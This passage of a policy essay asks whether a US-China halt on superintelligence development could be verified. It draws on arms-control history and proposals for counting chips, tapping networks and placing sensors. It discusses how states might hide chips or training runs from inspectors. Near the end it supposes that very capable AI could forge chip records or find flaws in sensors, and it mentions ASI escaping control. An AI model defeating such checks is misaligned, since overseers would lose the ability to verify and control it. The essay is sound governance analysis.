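A state's actions after its rival has plainly stopped are better evidence than its statements, though they are still hard to interpret. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany was no longer a rival, but partly because of Japan and the Soviet Union. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case in which adversaries chose restraint because they recognised a common danger. Yet the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in the world, even though the United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. This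 looks like a state racing because its rival held back. But Ken Alibek, who helped to run the programme before he left for the United States, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. Better proof of American restraint might have changed his superiors' minds if they believed this too, but not if they merely wanted the advantage.

Researchers would also need to know what leaders think their own restraint would achieve. If the other side continues, leaders have a safety reason to hold back if they believe a second reckless project would double the danger, but not if they believe one is as dangerous as two. Intelligence agencies and safety institutes could give their governments estimates of the risk from one project and from two, and this would not require the governments to trust each other.

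The United States and China may rank the outcomes differently. If Beijing sees less value in ASI than Washington does, it might hold back for its own reasons, at least for now. Whether there was a race would then depend mostly on how the United States responded.

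## Could a mutual halt be checked?

If the United States and China were each willing to give up ASI if the other did, each would still have to check whether the other was complying. In a trust dilemma, verification is most of the problem, because a state that is confident enough of its rival's restraint does not want to cheat.

How good the checks have to be depends partly on how suspicious each side is at the start. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Washington sees a 50% chance that Beijing will cheat on a halt. Suppose also that inspections would catch cheating 78% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspectors find nothing, Washington can be about 82% sure that Beijing has stopped. That would satisfy a government that needed 77% confidence before it held back, but not one that needed 90%.

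Katzke and Futerman expect imperfect checks to be enough. They think verification might mainly help start an agreement, and that trust would then grow as each side saw the other comply. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. But if a government starts out 80% sure that its rival will cheat, a clean inspection can make it 90% sure that the rival is complying only if inspections catch cheating 97% of the time. Years of talk about a race have probably left both governments closer to 80% sure than to 50%.

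### What inspectors learn by accident

States rarely agree to limit their arms, although arms races are expensive and leave most of them no safer. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), because a state could end that fear by letting its rival's inspectors in. But inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that its rival could use the information to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. If it is severe enough, no agreement can meet both requirements.

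Their clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to look inside them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, though it had none. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to know, since some American officials had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, but the case shows how a government can appear to be hiding weapons it doesn't have.

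States can avoid the trade-off if they can monitor each other's weapons well enough from outside. In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how few supplies its forces had, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, satellites made missile silos as easy to watch as battleships had been. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the change.

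Coe and Vaynman's model also shows why the speed of a secret project matters. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an agreement is worth 20 more to a state than no agreement. A secret project costs 1 in each period and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If inspectors find it first, the agreement collapses and the state loses that 20. When the project has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, inspectors have to catch it about 39% of the time to deter cheating. At a 20% chance, they have to catch it 94% of the time. At 25%, even perfect inspectors could not deter cheating, because the project would too often succeed before anyone could respond. An intelligence explosion might take only months, so inspectors would have to catch an ASI project well before the explosion began.

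### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

AI data centres might be as easy to monitor as battleships or as ambiguous as aircraft factories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a way to judge. It sorts 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more secrets in the process when the technology is widely used.

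| | Few uses | Used throughout the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range ballistic missiles | States can agree, but they rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections, as with warships and combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" in which agreements almost always fail, as with cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

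Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI to anyone who can't examine how it works, and they expect it to be part of so many weapons and products that no state would let a rival examine it.

Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but make an exception for ASI. They argue that an ASI project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that ASI is not yet part of any economy because nobody has finished building it. They suggest that a state could protect its secrets by keeping ASI training out of the buildings that run its military AI.

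Data centres are hard to hide, but their exteriors don't show what the chips inside are doing. A company can switch its chips from serving customers to training its next model without changing anything a satellite could photograph. As demand for AI grows, both countries will have more commercial data centres large enough for an ASI project.

AI research is even harder to pick out. In an intelligence explosion, many copies of an existing model would do much of the work by writing code and planning experiments, which from outside looks like the same model answering customers' questions. An agreement that banned large training runs but allowed all other uses would leave part of the feedback loop running. It would still slow the loop down, because researchers have to test many of their ideas by training models.

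The argument that ASI is separate from the economy has a similar weakness. An unfinished ASI earns nothing, but a company would build it with the same staff, chips and methods it uses for its commercial models. An inspector who could confirm that a training run was permitted might also learn how the company makes its best product. Anthropic would not let METR publish details that might help competitors, and it would presumably be even more guarded with Chinese inspectors.

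Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that ASI would be harder to control if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. For now, their claim holds better for a ban on building enormous new data centres than for limits on how existing ones are used.

Governments could also make the line clearer by banning more. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that this might have meant giving up too much. A ban on all large training runs would be a smaller sacrifice, because people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would only have to determine whether a large training run was taking place, not what it was for.

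### Counting chips and checking their work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how to check an agreement, and draws on 18 interviews with experts. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips' owners were describing their work truthfully and that no one was doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues propose six methods for doing this.

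| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have run | Unsolved technical problems, and a state may not trust a chip its rival designed |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
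| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work to see whether it adds up | Unsolved technical problems, and someone has to build the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
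| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other, as they already do | Adversarial, and outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Inspectors could compare the computing recorded by the sensors with the work the owner reports. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the sensors show that the chips were always busy but the owner can account for only 65 million chip-hours, inspectors would ask about the other 7 million. But if the measurements could be off by 3%, the owner could hide more than 2 million chip-hours, the equivalent of 3,000 chips running all month. A project that size is within the range that Baker and colleagues want to catch.

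Several weak detection methods can be strong when combined. If each of the six had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, at least one would catch it about 95% of the time. The three that rely on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and foreign spies) would together catch it 78% of the time. Real methods would be less independent than this, because a government that chose a small and very loyal staff could defeat all three of these at once.

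Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they also write that states could probably evade the methods based on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress, and that engineers have not yet built or seriously tested many of the devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, so states that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely mostly on them. The United States would probably learn less from them than China would, because employees of American companies already talk to reporters.

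The devices used to verify a halt could themselves be dangerous. A device that monitored a rival's chips might leak the models running on them, and one that could also switch the chips off would be a weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban large-scale training while letting people keep using existing services. Inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. Thousands of chips training a model together have to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question on its own. The treaty's technical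 body could therefore limit the connections between chips enough to make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. It could also monitor data centres from outside by measuring their power use, heat and network traffic.

Reinforcement learning makes this distinction between training and inference less clear. A model learning by trial and error spends much of its time generating attempts, which is inference, and the chips need to share results only occasionally. The limits would have to be tight enough to obstruct this kind of training too, which might slow some legitimate services.

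### What could escape

A government might hide some chips from the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, argues that secret data centres would be hard to find and recommends tracking the chips themselves. Few companies can make advanced chips, which makes them easier to track. Gordon Goldstein notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture, and he thinks a pause would be unenforceable unless somebody monitors the supply chain.

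But companies have already sold a great many chips, and China is building its own supply chain. An inventory of chips would have to be nearly complete. In a hypothetical country with five million advanced chips, if inspectors could account for 98% of them, the missing 2% would be 100,000 chips, enough for a large secret data centre. The inventory would be easier to compile now than after several more years of production.

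Better algorithms would make small stocks of chips more dangerous. Suppose negotiators ban any model that takes 100,000 chips three months to train. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, 12,500 chips will be able to train the same model in the same time after three years. If AI researchers speed this up to a doubling every three months, it will take only nine months. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. Unless the agreement restricted research as well as training, it would become steadily harder to enforce.

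The MIRI researchers also warn that it might be very difficult to build checks that could withstand very capable AI. A state with such a system could use it to forge a chip's records or find flaws in a sensor. The inspectors might have powerful AI too, but they would fail if they missed even one hidden project. This is another reason to start early, before either side has AI that could defeat the checks.

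Where states cannot verify limits on a technology itself, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting the uses of it that other states can observe. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after a violation. That delay might be tolerable for military drones, but such limits would be of little use against an ASI that gave its owner a decisive advantage or escaped control, because by then there might be no way to respond.

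### A treaty without inspectors and a treaty with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union hid much of its secret programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

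Inspectors might have missed the programme anyway, since a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would endanger its biodefence and trade secrets and still fail to catch determined cheats.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much better protected against cheating. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could easily miss the missiles' mobile launchers, so the two sides needed inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed a right to inspect "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that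 they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on radar and stealth technology.

The two governments settled for limited inspections. American inspectors watched the gates of a single Soviet missile factory. Their sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others. Soviet leaders had come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides knew that some cheating could go unnoticed, but they judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

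By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, because both governments wanted to limit how much the other learned. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the treaty among several abandoned agreements that had stabilised East-West competition. Continued inspections might not have prevented the dispute, but without them the governments had less evidence that both would accept.

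The treaties had different results partly because missiles are much easier to count than germs. Inspectors can count AI chips and data centres, much as they can count missiles, but algorithms and trained models, like germs, are easy to copy, easy to hide and useful for ordinary purposes. An agreement like the INF Treaty would therefore work best if it limited the hardware. Its equivalent of the sensor at the factory gate would be a network tap that reported only whether a training run was permitted. Baker and colleagues list the design of suitable taps among the unsolved engineering problems.

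### What companies and governments have offered

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a coordinated way to pause development. *When AI builds itself* said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

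Anthropic is less optimistic about detection than Katzke and Futerman. It writes that training runs are "far" easier to conceal than missile silos. The two views are compatible if Katzke and Futerman's is about new buildings and Anthropic's is about what people do in existing ones. Anthropic also says that verification systems like the INF Treaty's took decades to build, and it doubts that the world has that long. The INF negotiations took about seven years, but the superpowers had been arguing over inspections since the 1950s.

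Goldstein objects that Anthropic's account of how to manage self-improving AI never mentions China, without which no global pause is possible. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Inspections could make doubts about Anthropic's sincerity matter less, because Beijing could see for itself whether the company had stopped.

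On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a pause. Lifland and colleagues take pacing to mean controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a given capability level. Pacing would be harder to check than a complete halt, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

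Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording and that Sam Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The letter suggests that many signatories would stop if everyone else verifiably did, so the situation may be a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma in the headline. The signatories' claim that no company or country can risk slowing down alone is true in both.

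Governments have offered less. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do after 1963. But each government would decide what to report, and the hotline would not limit training or show how many chips the other side has. In November, President Trump was open to guardrails only if the United States did not fall far behind China, which he could not reliably judge without verification.

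The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for handling rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical side together. Governments that disagree about whether to halt could still take both steps, since neither would commit them to a pause. They could start by testing Baker and colleagues' sensors in one American and one Chinese data centre that run commercial work neither government considers secret.
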